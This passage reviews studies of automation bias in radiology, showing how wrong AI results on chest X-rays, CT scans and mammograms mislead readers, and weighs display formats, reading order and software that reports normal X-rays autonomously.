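The most direct test of this effect in lung cancer is *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023), in which six radiologists in Rhode Island read 90 frontal chest X-rays and decided which patients needed a follow-up CT scan. Half of the X-rays came from people with biopsy-confirmed lung cancer. Each radiologist read the whole set four times, with an average of almost four months between sessions. They had no help in the first session. In the other three, they believed they were testing different AI programs, but a member of the research team had chosen every result in advance. Each result appeared as "Normal" or "Abnormal" in the corner of the image, and an experimenter read it aloud.

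The invented results were right for 78 of the X-rays. Four X-rays with cancer were labelled "Normal", and eight without cancer were labelled "Abnormal". The three assisted sessions used the same results and differed only in how the team presented them. In one session, the team told the radiologists that the AI result would be kept in the patient's file. In another, the team told them that it would not be kept. In the last, the team told them that it would be kept, and a box outlined the suspicious area on every "Abnormal" X-ray.

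One radiologist didn't fully believe the cover story, so the team analysed the other five. The table covers only the 12 X-rays with wrong results and gives 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Session | Cancers missed when the result was "Normal" | False alarms when the result was "Abnormal" |
|---|---|---|
| No AI result | 2.7% (0.4–16.0) | 51.4% (19.4–82.3) |
| Result kept on file | 33.0% (21.5–46.9) | 86.0% (67.5–94.8) |
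| Result deleted | 26.7% (17.7–38.1) | 80.5% (59.0–92.2) |
| Result kept, with a box | 20.7% (9.4–39.6) | 80.5% (52.7–93.8) |

Radiologists almost never missed these four cancers when reading unaided, but they missed between a fifth and a third of them after the software wrongly reported "Normal". All the increases in errors over unaided reading were statistically significant except the rise in false alarms with a box, which was just short of significance. When the software's result was right, the radiologists were more accurate than without it.

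These percentages come from only 20 readings per session, because five radiologists each read four X-rays. So 33.0% is six or seven missed cancers, and 20.7% is about four. The increase from almost no missed cancers is large enough to take seriously. The apparent benefit of the box is less certain, because it amounts to two or three readings and the session with boxes always came last, when the radiologists had already seen the X-rays three times.

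Bernstein and colleagues think the effect is probably larger in practice, because they had to choose cancers that radiologists would usually find, and they presume that readers are harder to mislead about such cases. But other features of the experiment could have exaggerated the effect. The radiologists heard the word "Normal" spoken aloud, whereas many commercial products leave an unflagged X-ray blank, which is a weaker message. The radiologists also had no patient history, side view or earlier image to consult, and their mistakes could not harm a patient. The share of cancers was far higher than in a clinic, and *Reader bias in breast cancer screening* warns that a reading list enriched with cancers may shift a reader's threshold without the reader noticing. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that wrong results mislead radiologists, but a poor estimate of how often this happens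 in ordinary work.

### Strong and weak software

Radiologists might guard against software errors by trusting good software more than bad. In *Effect of human-AI Interaction on detection of malignant lung nodules*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2023) tested this in Seoul with 20 chest radiologists and 10 residents (radiologists in training). All 30 read 120 chest X-rays, half of them from people with lung cancer. The team then divided the readers into two groups of equal ability, and both groups read the X-rays again with software. One group used a program trained on a full set of images, and the other used a weaker version trained on a tenth of it. Nobody told the readers that there were two versions.

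| | Strong software | Weak software |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve, alone | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Area under the curve, with software | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Readings changed to follow the software | 224 of 334 (67%) | 229 of 386 (59%) |

Only the strong software improved accuracy. With it, the share of cancers that readers found rose from 53% to 63%, and specificity rose from 88% to 94%. Both groups were reading the X-rays for the second time, so practice can't explain the difference between them.

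The readers followed the weak software less often than the strong software, but only by eight percentage points. The two programs' accuracy differed much more on X-rays of intermediate difficulty, where the strong one was right 85% of the time and the weak one 45%. The readers apparently had some sense of how good their software was, but not enough to adjust to it fully. The group using the weak software ended with the same average as before, which could easily hide extra cancers found in some readings and cancers missed in others.

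The Radiological Society of North America's press release *High Accuracy AI Improves Lung Cancer Detection* (2023) describes one case in which software led a radiologist to correct a mistake and another in which it led a radiologist to make one. In the first, a radiologist with 16 years' experience initially read a 71-year-old man's X-ray as normal, then changed the reading after the strong software marked an area overlapping the right side of the diaphragm. The man had a 6.8 cm cancer there. In the second, a radiologist with 17 years' experience correctly marked a mass in the right upper lung of a 65-year-old man, but changed the reading to normal in the second session after the weak software gave a normal result. The man had a 3 cm invasive adenocarcinoma.

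Chang Min Park, who led the research, concludes that AI helps radiologists only if it performs at least as well as they do. Two programs are too few to establish this. A program that is worse than radiologists overall could still help them if it caught cancers they missed and they could tell when to believe it. But the Seoul results suggest that readers are not very good at judging when to believe it. One member of the research team worked for Lunit.

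### Missed cancers and false prompts on mammograms

Several of the larger experiments come from breast imaging. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) recorded the eye movements of ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers interpreted 60 mammograms, first alone and then, six weeks later, with commercial software from Lunit. The software showed a prompt wherever its suspicion score reached 10 out of 100. The team deliberately included 14 cancers that the software missed and 14 cancer-free mammograms on which it showed a prompt.

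For the 14 cancers that the software missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% alone to 39% with the software. A typical reader found ten of these cancers unaided but only five or six with the software. Bernstein and colleagues cite a similar result from a 2004 experiment by Alberdi and colleagues, in which older software missed cancers on mammograms. Readers using that software recognised the cancers 21% of the time, compared with 46% for a separate group without it.

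False prompts had the opposite effect from the one in Rhode Island. On the 14 cancer-free mammograms with prompts, median specificity rose from 21% to 39%, so readers raised fewer false alarms with the software. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reproduces one of these mammograms. Six of the ten readers had marked something suspicious on it without the software. When the software showed them three prompts, two scoring 35 and one scoring 10, only two readers still marked anything.

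The low scores may explain the difference. A prompt with a score of 10 out of 100 can reassure a reader who was already worried about that spot, whereas "Abnormal" with no score doesn't indicate any uncertainty. Showing the location probably matters less, because the boxes in Rhode Island made little difference to false alarms.

The choice of mammograms may also have contributed. When reading alone, the readers had wrongly called 11 of the 14 mammograms suspicious, which left much more room for improvement than for decline. They may also have become more reluctant to call anything suspicious in the second round, which alone would lower sensitivity and raise specificity. The experiment can't rule this out because the session with software always came second.

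Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, concludes from the result that false prompts pose a comparatively low risk to a radiologist's judgement. This seems too optimistic for lung cancer, given what happened in Rhode Island. A study in Milan also found that wrong advice could change decisions on mammograms. Readers followed deliberately incorrect recommendations in about a third of cases, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*.

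### How much experience protects

Experienced radiologists resist wrong output better in some experiments but not others. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of suspicion for breast images. A made-up AI system suggested a grade for each. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

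| Radiologists | Correct grade when the suggestion was right | Correct grade when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists graded fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. But nobody graded the mammograms without suggestions, so harder images in the group with wrong suggestions could partly explain the lower accuracy. Requiring an exact grade is also strict, because a radiologist who is one step off counts as wrong even if the patient's care would be the same.

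*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* describes a similar pattern in brain scans. When nine readers looked for aneurysms, false AI marks reduced the number of scans that inexperienced readers rated unremarkable from 19 to 7 out of 30. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced ones.

The evidence from chest X-rays is less clear. In Seoul, readers' accuracy with the software was not associated with their experience with AI or their attitudes to it. The radiologist who gave up a correct diagnosis of a 3 cm cancer had 17 years' experience. A department therefore has little basis for exempting senior staff from precautions against automation bias.

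### From the breast to the lung

These effects may be larger or smaller for lung images than for mammograms. A mammogram reader in a screening programme is mostly deciding whether a woman might have breast cancer. A radiologist reading a chest X-ray is also looking for infection, fluid, heart failure and broken ribs, and so has reasons to keep searching even if the nodule software marks nothing. This might make it less harmful when the software misses a cancer. But a wrong label can mislead in more ways when there are more possible diagnoses. If the software labels a cancer as pneumonia, for example, the radiologist has a plausible explanation for what the image shows.

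Checking a false mark also differs between mammograms and chest X-rays. Mammography normally provides two views of each breast, so a radiologist can look for the marked spot in the other view, but many chest X-rays consist of one frontal image. The threshold for acting may differ too, because a suspicious mammogram brings a healthy woman back for more tests, while a doubtful chest X-ray often leads to a quick CT scan.

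The lung experiments in this section leave a bigger gap on CT, because they all used X-rays, which show the whole chest in a single image. A chest CT scan can have hundreds of slices, and a radiologist who is short of time might rely more heavily on the software's marks to decide where to look. The X-ray results may therefore not apply unchanged to CT.

### Commercial tools and consecutive patients

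Sets of cases built around software errors can show that readers go wrong, but not how much this matters among ordinary patients. A study by Lemke and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich, described in EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading Without Improving Accuracy*, came closer by using chest X-rays from 1,200 consecutive patients. Five readers with one to six years' experience, whom Omnicuris' *AI in chest radiography* (2026) describes as residents, interpreted the X-rays once alone and once with each of four commercial tools, with at least two weeks between sessions.

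None of the tools consistently improved diagnostic accuracy. For lung nodules and for fluid around the lungs, several pairings of reader and tool did worse than the reader alone because the readers reported more false positives. Three of the five readers were still faster with software, by a median of 6 to 17 seconds per case, and four felt more confident.

This combination is worrying because a more confident resident is less likely to ask for help. Some of the pairings did lead to fewer requests for a senior radiologist's opinion, which saves time if the resident is right but removes a second chance to catch the mistake if the resident is wrong.

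The extra false positives fit the Rhode Island results better than the mammography results. Their number may be slightly overstated because the reference standard was the final clinical report, plus CT findings where available, and such reports miss some real nodules. The study provides little evidence about senior radiologists.

### A reader who followed almost every box

Radiologists can respond very differently to the same software, and an average across readers can hide this. Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, recorded the eye movements of three radiologists in Japan as they read 180 chest X-rays. The team had placed boxes to imitate software with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity, and told the radiologists those figures. In the first session, the boxes appeared as soon as the image did. At least two weeks later,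 the radiologists read the same X-rays without boxes.

The table gives the number of X-rays each radiologist read correctly, first without boxes and then with them, calculated from the published percentages.

| X-rays | 11 years' experience | 5 years' experience | 1 year's experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodule, correct box (96) | 67 → 80 | 79 → 95 | 61 → 82 |
| Nodule, no box (12) | 7 → 8 | 8 → 2 | 5 → 7 |
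| Nodule, box in the wrong place (12) | 7 → 9 | 8 → 0 | 6 → 6 |
| No nodule, false box (12) | 12 → 11 | 7 → 2 | 12 → 10 |
| No nodule, no box (48) | 45 → 35 | 31 → 47 | 46 → 42 |

The radiologist with five years' experience seems to have followed the boxes almost completely. Of the 24 nodules without a correct box, this reader found 16 when reading alone and only two when boxes were shown. The other two radiologists found slightly more of those nodules with boxes than without.

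With the imitation software, the same radiologist's overall sensitivity rose from 79% to 81% and specificity from 63% to 82%, because gains on correctly marked nodules made up for losses on the others. These final figures are almost exactly those of the software alone, so the radiologist's check added very little to it. A hospital that measured only overall accuracy would see the improvement but not how little the check added.

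One reader's results don't establish a trend, and the session with boxes always came first, but the comparison is still a good reason to look at radiologists individually. If two radiologists in a department check the output properly and a third mostly copies it, the department's average is a poor guide to how accurately the third reads patients' images.

### Searching less

If radiologists look less carefully at unmarked areas, they may never see the cancer the software missed. The eye-tracking results give this explanation some support. Taib and colleagues found that readers paused their gaze slightly less often on mammograms with missed cancers when they had software (0.44 times per second, compared with 0.47 without it). AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* reports that radiologists in another mammography study, led by Jessie Gommers in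 the Netherlands, spent more time on the areas the software flagged and less on the rest of the breast.

However, Taib and colleagues measured a very small change, less than one pause over a 25-second reading. It's hard to see how that alone could cut sensitivity from 71% to 39%, although the change could have been larger than average in the area that mattered.

When a box correctly marked a nodule on a chest X-ray, the Japanese radiologists reached the nodule 1.3 seconds sooner, but spent 4.9 seconds longer on the image and covered about 10 percentage points more of the lungs. Matsumoto and colleagues limited this analysis to correctly marked nodules, so it can't show whether the radiologists searched less when a box was missing. The radiologist who followed nearly every box was also the fastest of the three, and covered only about half of the lung area with or without boxes. Radiologists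 who rely heavily on software may be those who already read quickly.

### Seeing the cancer and deferring to the software

A radiologist can also notice an abnormality but then defer to the software's result. Bernstein and colleagues compare this to an appeal to authority. The 3 cm cancer in Seoul looks like an example, since a radiologist who had already marked it is unlikely to have overlooked it completely the second time.

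An online experiment with 220 American doctors, 132 of them radiologists, gives stronger evidence. Most were residents. Each doctor studied a chest X-ray before seeing any advice, so the advice could not have shortened that first search. The advice was invented and was wrong for two of each doctor's eight cases. The doctors gave the correct diagnosis in 89% of cases when the advice was right and 25% when it was wrong. In one case, the patient had a broken rib and the wrong advice was that the X-ray showed a lung nodule. Of the 58 doctors who saw that advice, 8 gave the correct answer, compared with 87 of the 161 who saw the right advice.

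The experiment had no group without advice, so the fall from 89% to 25% exaggerates the harm. Some doctors would have made mistakes anyway, as the broken rib shows. Searching less can't be the whole explanation if doctors accept wrong advice after they have looked.

A checklist that makes radiologists look behind the heart could help if they are searching less, but it would do little for a radiologist who has seen the shadow there and dismissed it.

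### Contradicting a result on file

Radiologists may also agree with the software because a record of their disagreement could count against them later. Bernstein and colleagues tested this by telling the readers either that the AI result would stay in the patient's file or that nobody would save it. After a wrong "Abnormal" result, false alarms were more common when the result stayed on file (86.0% compared with 80.5%). Missed cancers after a wrong "Normal" result were also more common when it stayed on file (33.0% compared with 26.7%), but this difference could be due to chance.

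Whether the readers believed the result would be saved mattered much less than the result itself. Even when they believed it would not be saved, a wrong "Normal" raised the share of cancers they missed from 2.7% to 26.7%. The readers knew they were taking part in research and could not be sued, so the experiment may understate how much a permanent record matters at work.

### Distrust after many false alarms

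Radiologists can also make mistakes by ignoring the software when it is right. A statement by five radiology societies, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, calls the tendency to reject a machine's information "algorithmic aversion" and describes it as the opposite of automation bias. In the Japanese experiment, the most experienced radiologist misread 16 of the 96 X-rays on which a box correctly marked the nodule, though some of those readings may have been reasonable doubts about faint shadows.

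False alarms plausibly cause such distrust. The readers in Seoul followed the weaker software less often even though nobody had told them it was weak, so they may have noticed its mistakes.

Experiments with many cancer cases are a poor way to measure this effect. In Rhode Island, 41 of the 49 "Abnormal" results were right, so a radiologist had good reason to take each one seriously. In the imaginary department described earlier, which runs software on X-rays from family doctors' patients, about 21 of every 22 flags are false alarms. After months of this, a radiologist might well start to dismiss flags out of habit. A few reading sessions in which most flags are right can't show whether that happens.

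### Boxes, scores and deleted results

The evidence for changing the display is inconsistent, and it comes from experiments in which no patient's care depended on the answer. Boxes seemed to reduce missed cancers in Rhode Island, but these cancers had no box because their result was "Normal", so any benefit must have been indirect. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the boxes on other X-rays saved the readers effort, which left them more attention for the unmarked ones. This is possible, but practice could also explain the improvement.

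Tang, Lai and colleagues (2023) compared displays more directly in *Impact of different artificial intelligence user interfaces*. Ten radiologists looked for nodules and masses on 140 chest X-rays, either without AI or with one of three kinds of AI output.

| Output | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| None | 0.82 |
| Text only | 0.87 |
| Text and confidence score | 0.77 |
| Text, confidence score and overlay on the image | 0.80 |

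Only the plain-text display significantly improved the radiologists' performance, but eight of the ten preferred the version with text, score and overlay. A hospital that chooses a display by asking its radiologists which they like could therefore pick one that doesn't help them. The experiment measured performance on all the X-rays together, so it doesn't show which display best protects radiologists when the software is wrong.

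The online experiment with 220 doctors measured the effects of right and wrong advice separately. It also compared two kinds of explanation. Some doctors saw a box around the area that supported the advice, and others saw a typical example of the suggested disease beside the patient's X-ray. When the advice was right, doctors who saw boxes were correct in 93% of cases, compared with 85% for those who saw examples. When it was wrong, the figures were 24% and 26%, a difference well within chance. Boxes also led doctors to agree with the advice more quickly, whether it was right or wrong. Boxes may therefore help radiologists use correct output without protecting them against wrong output.

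Dratsch has suggested showing the probability of each result, according to RSNA's *AI bias may impair accuracy*. In the British mammography experiment, the low scores beside the false prompts may have helped readers dismiss those prompts. But adding a score to the text brought no improvement in the experiment by Tang and colleagues, and many radiologists could mistake a nodule score for the patient's chance of having cancer.

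Deleting the software's results is the hardest option to justify. The benefit in Rhode Island was about two fewer false alarms in 40 readings, and a department that deletes results can no longer compare them with its reports to find missed cancers or software faults.

*LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* (Spitzer and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which radiologists received written advice from large language models, programs that generate text. Radiologists did best when the advice came with step-by-step reasoning. A list of possible diagnoses, a format familiar to doctors, made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions. The result is promising for written advice, but it may not apply to nodule software that produces a box and a number.

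### Training and thresholds

Warning radiologists that software makes mistakes doesn't seem to be enough to stop them from following its wrong output. The three radiologists in Japan knew that the boxes had a sensitivity and specificity of 80%, and one radiologist still followed nearly all of the boxes. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a trial in which wrong advice from a model misled physicians even though they had been trained in AI. Sánchez cautions that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or studies with limited designs.

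More specific training might work better. Dratsch proposes teaching users how a system reaches its results and making sure they feel responsible for their own decisions. A department could also show its radiologists cancers that its own software has missed, such as masses or tumours behind the heart, so that they know when a blank result is least reliable. None of the experiments above tested these ideas. Stressing responsibility could even backfire, since a radiologist who fears blame may find it safer to agree with the software.

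Lowering the software's threshold would leave fewer missed cancers for radiologists to find. Taib and colleagues recommend prioritizing the avoidance of false negatives, because their mammogram readers could dismiss false prompts. They add that this should not increase the number of prompts, since median reading time rose from 25 seconds with no prompts to 34 seconds with four or more. A lower threshold would produce more prompts, so meeting both conditions would take better software. The false positives in Rhode Island and Munich suggest that chest X-ray readers may not dismiss false marks as easily as the mammogram readers did.

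A department can test how its own radiologists respond to wrong output. Sánchez argues that researchers should measure clinicians' performance directly, both with AI and without it, and a hospital can do this on a small scale with its frozen test set. If the software finds 80% of cancers, it would miss about 12 in a set of 62. If five radiologists read those 12 among ordinary X-rays, once with the output and once without, the hospital would have 60 readings of missed cancers under each condition, three times as many as in Rhode Island. About half of the radiologists should start with the output and the rest without it, so that practice doesn't favour either condition.

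## Choosing when the radiologist sees the output

A department can decide when its radiologists see the software's output, even though it can't prevent the software's mistakes. The timing affects how much reading the radiologists do and how easily a wrong result can mislead them.

| Arrangement | Time cost | Errors it can catch | Errors it invites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second reader: the marks appear after the radiologist's own reading | A full reading plus a second look | Cancers the radiologist overlooked | Extra false alarms, and a hurried first reading |
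| Concurrent reader: the marks are on screen throughout | A little more or less than reading alone | Cancers the radiologist would overlook, and some of the radiologist's own false alarms | Less searching where the software marks nothing |
| First reader: software replaces the first of two doctors | Saves one doctor's reading but adds false marks to check | Cancers the remaining doctor would overlook | Cancers that only the replaced doctor would have seen |
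| Software alone for images it calls normal | Saves the whole reading of those images | Cancers in other patients whose X-rays would have waited longer | Missed cancers on images that no radiologist sees |

### After the radiologist's own reading

The radiologist first reads the image unaided and records an opinion, so that the software's marks cannot influence the initial search. The radiologist then opens the marks, checks each one and can add a finding to the report.

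Reading the scan before seeing the software's output doesn't fully protect the radiologist's later decision, as the online experiment with 220 doctors showed. A department could therefore let radiologists add findings after seeing the software's marks, but not withdraw a finding just because the software didn't mark it. Radiologists who rely on the software to catch what they miss might also rush the first reading.

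*Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* covers five CT studies in which radiologists read the scan first and then saw the software's marks. They found 21% to 73% of nodules on their own and 38% to 86% after seeing the marks. The ranges are wide because the studies used different nodules, readers and programs, and older programs built on hand-designed features were eligible for the review. Reading took about 78 seconds longer on average, with a confidence interval from 58 seconds shorter to 213 seconds longer. The increase isn't statistically significant, but a second look after a complete reading must take some time.

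Showing radiologists only the cases where the software disagrees with the finished report takes less of their time, at least on X-rays. It would save less time on CT, where disagreements seem to be much more common.

### During the reading

With a concurrent reader, the radiologist opens the image with the software's marks already on it, or can call them up at any point. The radiologist searches the image and checks the marks at the same time. This avoids a separate second look, but it also gives the software the most influence over where the radiologist looks.

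In *Deep Learning Model with Nodule Indexing Tailored to Early-Stage Lung Cancer Detection*, Schroeder, Cormier and colleagues had 16 American radiologists read 340 CT scans with and without software, a month apart. Average sensitivity was 58.5% without the software and 72.7% with it. Yee reports in *AI improves radiologists' performance for identifying lung cancer on CT* that the team describes this as a 24.3% increase, which is relative to the original 58.5%. The absolute gain was 14.2 percentage points, so with the software the radiologists found about 14 more of every 100 lesions they should have found.

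Specificity stayed at about 92%, and average reading time fell from 133 to 116 seconds. The software made 1.37 false marks per scan, so the radiologists must have dismissed most of them. They seem to have dismissed some correct marks too, because the software alone had a sensitivity of 80.4%, higher than the radiologists reached with its help.

The software had many chances to help. Cancer was present in 39% of the scans, and 64 of the 91 small cancers came from early rounds of a large American screening trial, including some that the trial's original readers had missed.

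A randomised trial in Seoul gives a better idea of ordinary work. In *Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Lung Nodule Evaluation on Low-Dose Chest CT in Asymptomatic Individuals*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues studied 911 people who had chosen to have a low-dose CT scan as part of a health check. They randomly assigned each scan to be read by a radiologist with or without AI software.

| | Without software (464) | With software (447) |
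|---|---|---|
| Reading time per scan | 172 seconds | 187 seconds |
| Scans with any reported nodule | 32.6% | 52.9% |
| Scans in Lung-RADS category 3 or 4 | 10.3% | 16.9% |
| Scans with advice to have a follow-up scan | 7.4% | 15.3% |
| Lung cancers diagnosed within about seven months | 0 | 0 |

Recommendations for follow-up scans doubled, and positive results (categories 3 and 4) rose by nearly two-thirds. The 15-second difference in reading time could be due to chance.

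So far, none of the extra findings has turned out to be cancer. But seven months is a short time, since people with a category 3 nodule usually wait six months for their next scan and some hazy cancers grow for years. The trial was also small, so even with no cancers among 447 people, the true rate could be as high as about 0.7%. Few cancers were likely in any case, because these people had no symptoms and weren't selected by smoking history.

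In a pilot at six European hospitals, software flagged nodules on CT scans that doctors had ordered for other reasons, and 1.6% of the flagged patients had early lung cancer (McNulty, 2026). At that rate, the 66 extra positive results per 1,000 scans in Seoul would include about one cancer, but the European patients were different, so the true number could easily be lower or higher. Hwang's team calls the extra nodules "clinically actionable", which means only that guidelines recommend acting on them.

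If the 15-second difference is real, it adds about four hours of reading per 1,000 scans. Reading the 79 extra follow-up scans would add about four more hours, not counting the patients' time and worry.

The researchers suggest two reasons why the software saved no time, according to AuntMinnie's *AI boosts lung nodule detection but doesn't reduce interpretation time*. The software did not fit smoothly into the hospital's image system, and radiologists may check its output more carefully when a patient's care depends on it. The second reason could also explain why the radiologists in Schroeder's study were faster with software, since their readings did not affect patients' care.

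Other reports on time are mixed. *The Lithuanian Lung Cancer Screening Model* gives a time of eight minutes for reading and reporting a first screening scan with software and ten minutes without it. *Impact of lung cancer screening on the workload of radiology professionals* reports a survey of screening staff in which 17 people said AI had not changed their workload and 11 said AI had reduced it.

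*Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* cites a study in which software saved 1.5 seconds per chest X-ray, or less than eight hours over 18,680 X-rays. The saving came only from X-rays on which the software found nothing, where a shorter search is most dangerous.

### Software in place of the first reader

Two doctors read every X-ray in Japan's lung cancer screening. *Can AI substitute the first reader in chest radiograph screening?* tested whether software could replace the first doctor. The team ran three research software programs on past X-rays and compared them with 13 first readers who had a median of ten years' experience. The programs came from LPIXEL, which employs some of the team.

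| First reader | Suspected cancers detected | False positives per 1,000 X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 59.3% | 2 |
| Software A | 65.8% | 81 |
| Software B | 62.5% | 65 |
| Software C | 77.3% | 147 |

All three programs detected more of the suspected cancers than the doctors did. But the 1,847 X-rays all came from people already referred for further tests after double reading, and the expert second reader's judgement was the reference standard. The comparison therefore did not measure whether the programs could find cancers that both doctors had missed.

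The team did not systematically check which lesions were cancer, so the percentages are shares of the lesions the second reader considered suspicious, not sensitivities for cancer.

A more basic problem with using this set to choose a first reader is that the second reader had accepted every lesion in it, whereas a first reader is useful mainly for catching cancers the second would overlook. Some of the lesions may have caught the second reader's attention only because the first had reported them, but the study's data don't show which ones. A program could therefore outperform the doctors on these X-rays and still help the second reader less than they do.

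The false-positive comparison is biased in the doctors' favour. It used 5,784 X-rays classed as normal after double reading, from people who stayed free of chest disease for at least two years. This excluded any X-ray on which both doctors had raised a false alarm. Double reading led to only 9 referrals for suspected cancer per 1,000 X-rays, so the doctors' joint false alarms can't have exceeded that rate. Even allowing for these, the software clearly raised more false alarms.

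At these rates, the second reader would see about six or seven correct marks and 65 to 147 false ones per 1,000 X-rays. This is manageable if the reader can dismiss each false mark in a few seconds, but the study didn't show the marks to any second reader, so it did not measure that time. The experiments on misleading output suggest that some readers would follow the marks too readily and others might learn to ignore them.

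Replacing one doctor with software also means that only one person searches each image. To keep that search independent, the service could have the remaining doctor read the X-ray before seeing the software's marks. The software would then be a second reader in practice, but each X-ray would still need one fewer doctor.

### Ruling out normal CT scans

A service saves much more time if radiologists read only the scans that the software flags. *Updates in Lung Cancer Screening* describes a simulation of three ways to use software on low-dose CT: as an assistant during every reading, as a backup that prompts a second look, and as a pre-screener that removes negative scans. Only pre-screening improved on unaided reading in all the measures reported. It cut the average reading time from 164 to 143 seconds and the share of people recalled from 22.1% to 20.8%. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) adds that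 pre-screening did not significantly reduce sensitivity for nodules that needed action.

*The Stockholm Pilot study for Lung cancer Screening (Stockholm PLUS)* (Grundberg, Kalinowska and colleagues, 2026) examined the same idea on the first scans of 990 women aged 54 to 74 with a long history of smoking. Two radiologists read every scan, and a Siemens program measured the nodules. The radiologists classed 207 scans as positive or intermediate, meaning that they showed a nodule of 6 mm or more that needed follow-up or tests. The software missed the nodule in 23 of these scans and put another six in too low a category, for a combined error rate of 14%.

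The software correctly classed 489 scans (49%) as negative, which the team presents as the possible reduction in workload. A service that relied on the software would also have removed 23 to 29 scans with a nodule that the study's rules said to follow, about one in 20 of all the scans removed from the radiologist's workload. The exact number is uncertain because a positive scan that the software downgraded to intermediate would still have reached a radiologist.

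It is less clear whether these mistakes matter. The program is designed to detect solid nodules and the solid parts of mixed ones, while the Stockholm rules counted nodules of any density. When the team applied the 2025 European volume-based criteria, all 29 cases became negative.

The software also flagged every cancer that doctors had treated by April 2025. That is reassuring, but with only 15 cancers, a program that misses 18% of cancers would still find them all about one time in 20. Another 14 women with positive scans had no diagnosis or treatment by then, mainly because their lesions were small and hazy. The program is worst at detecting such lesions, so the cancers it is most likely to miss were not yet in the count.

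The comparison also favours the software because both radiologists could see its report while reading, and may have agreed with it more often than they would have on their own. Any nodule the report led them to overlook would be missing from the 29.

The Stockholm radiologists also reported severe emphysema, calcium in the heart's arteries and tumours outside the lung, but the team's analysis of the software covered only nodules. Removing half the scans from the radiologists' list would therefore save half the reading only if the service stopped looking for these other problems or found another way to detect them.

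A UK team estimated a larger reduction in workload. Health Imaging's *AI reduces CT lung cancer screening workload by nearly 80%* reports that software used as a first reader had a negative predictive value of 99.8% and flagged every cancer that a tissue test had confirmed. Differences in what counts as a positive scan probably explain part of the gap between 49% and 80%. The Stockholm team expects its reduction to grow under the volume-based criteria.

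Mount Sinai (2026) describes a system under development that would clear scans showing no change since the previous year. This seems safer than judging a single scan on its own, but it would not help with a person's first scan, and a slow-growing cancer can look unchanged after one year.

### Products that report normal X-rays

ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, is the best-known product for reporting normal X-rays without a radiologist. It received a CE mark in March 2022, according to AuntMinnie's *AI autonomous reporting could improve workflows*. The mark allows a company to sell a device in the European Union. ChestLink is in class IIb, the second-highest of the four risk classes. The Swedish company Sectra completed its purchase of Oxipit in April 2026 and described ChestLink as the first product with this certification for autonomous chest X-ray analysis (Sectra (2026)).

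ChestLink separates adult chest X-rays that it classes as normal with high confidence from the rest. According to Sectra's *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI*, the software reports and signs off the normal ones itself and sends the others to radiologists with its findings marked. Before a hospital starts using it, Oxipit runs the software on the hospital's past X-rays to estimate how many it could report. The company gives a range of 15% to 40% of daily reporting.

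A clinic in Kaunas, Lithuania, uses ChestLink for preventive check-ups of employees, drivers and people going to work abroad. The clinic does 110,000 chest examinations a year, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Oxipit secures Lithuanian ChestLink contract*, which does not report how many the software cleared or got wrong. Oxipit (2025) announced a pilot at Norway's Vestre Viken hospital trust to test both automation and decision support. A hospital in Cyprus chose a more cautious version in which the software drafts the report, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *German Medical Institute selects Oxipit for chest x-ray AI*.

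The United States is further behind. Aidoc, an imaging software company, is developing a tool that drafts preliminary chest X-ray reports covering more than 100 findings (Reuter, 2026, *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays*). The tool received a breakthrough designation in June 2026, which gives the developer closer contact with the FDA during review but does not authorise sale. The designation covers four life-threatening findings, and the tool is for investigational use only (Imaging Technology News, 2026). UK law still requires a person to sign off each report.

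### How many X-rays software can clear

*Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 11 studies of software that sorts normal from abnormal X-rays. The table shows five of them. "Abnormal" covers many conditions besides cancer, and the reviewers estimated most of the counts from published percentages.

| Study population | X-rays | Cleared by software | Abnormal X-rays among those cleared | Sensitivity | Negative predictive value |
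|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish hospital patients (ChestLink) | 1,529 | 130 (9%) | 10 | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Singapore hospital patients | 20,944 | 5,989 (29%) | 299 | 97.6% | 95.0% |
| Visa applicants in the United Arab Emirates | 1,309,443 | 936,252 (71%) | 749 | 96.2% | 99.9% |
| General population in India | 1,012,851 | 1,010,825 (99.8%) | 1,011 | 66.7% | 99.9% |
| Preventive check-ups in Moscow | 575,549 | 315,491 (55%) | 290 | 99.9% | 99.9% |

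In Denmark, ChestLink cleared 28% of the normal X-rays, but only 9% of all X-rays, because most of these hospital patients had something abnormal. The review mistakenly gives 28% as the share of all X-rays.

Oxipit's *ChestLink autonomous AI application clinical performance* reports a sensitivity of 99.8% and a specificity of 36.4% in a Finnish study of primary care patients. At those rates, ChestLink would have cleared about 1,700 of the 9,579 X-rays, or 18%. It would probably clear a smaller share in a department with sicker patients.

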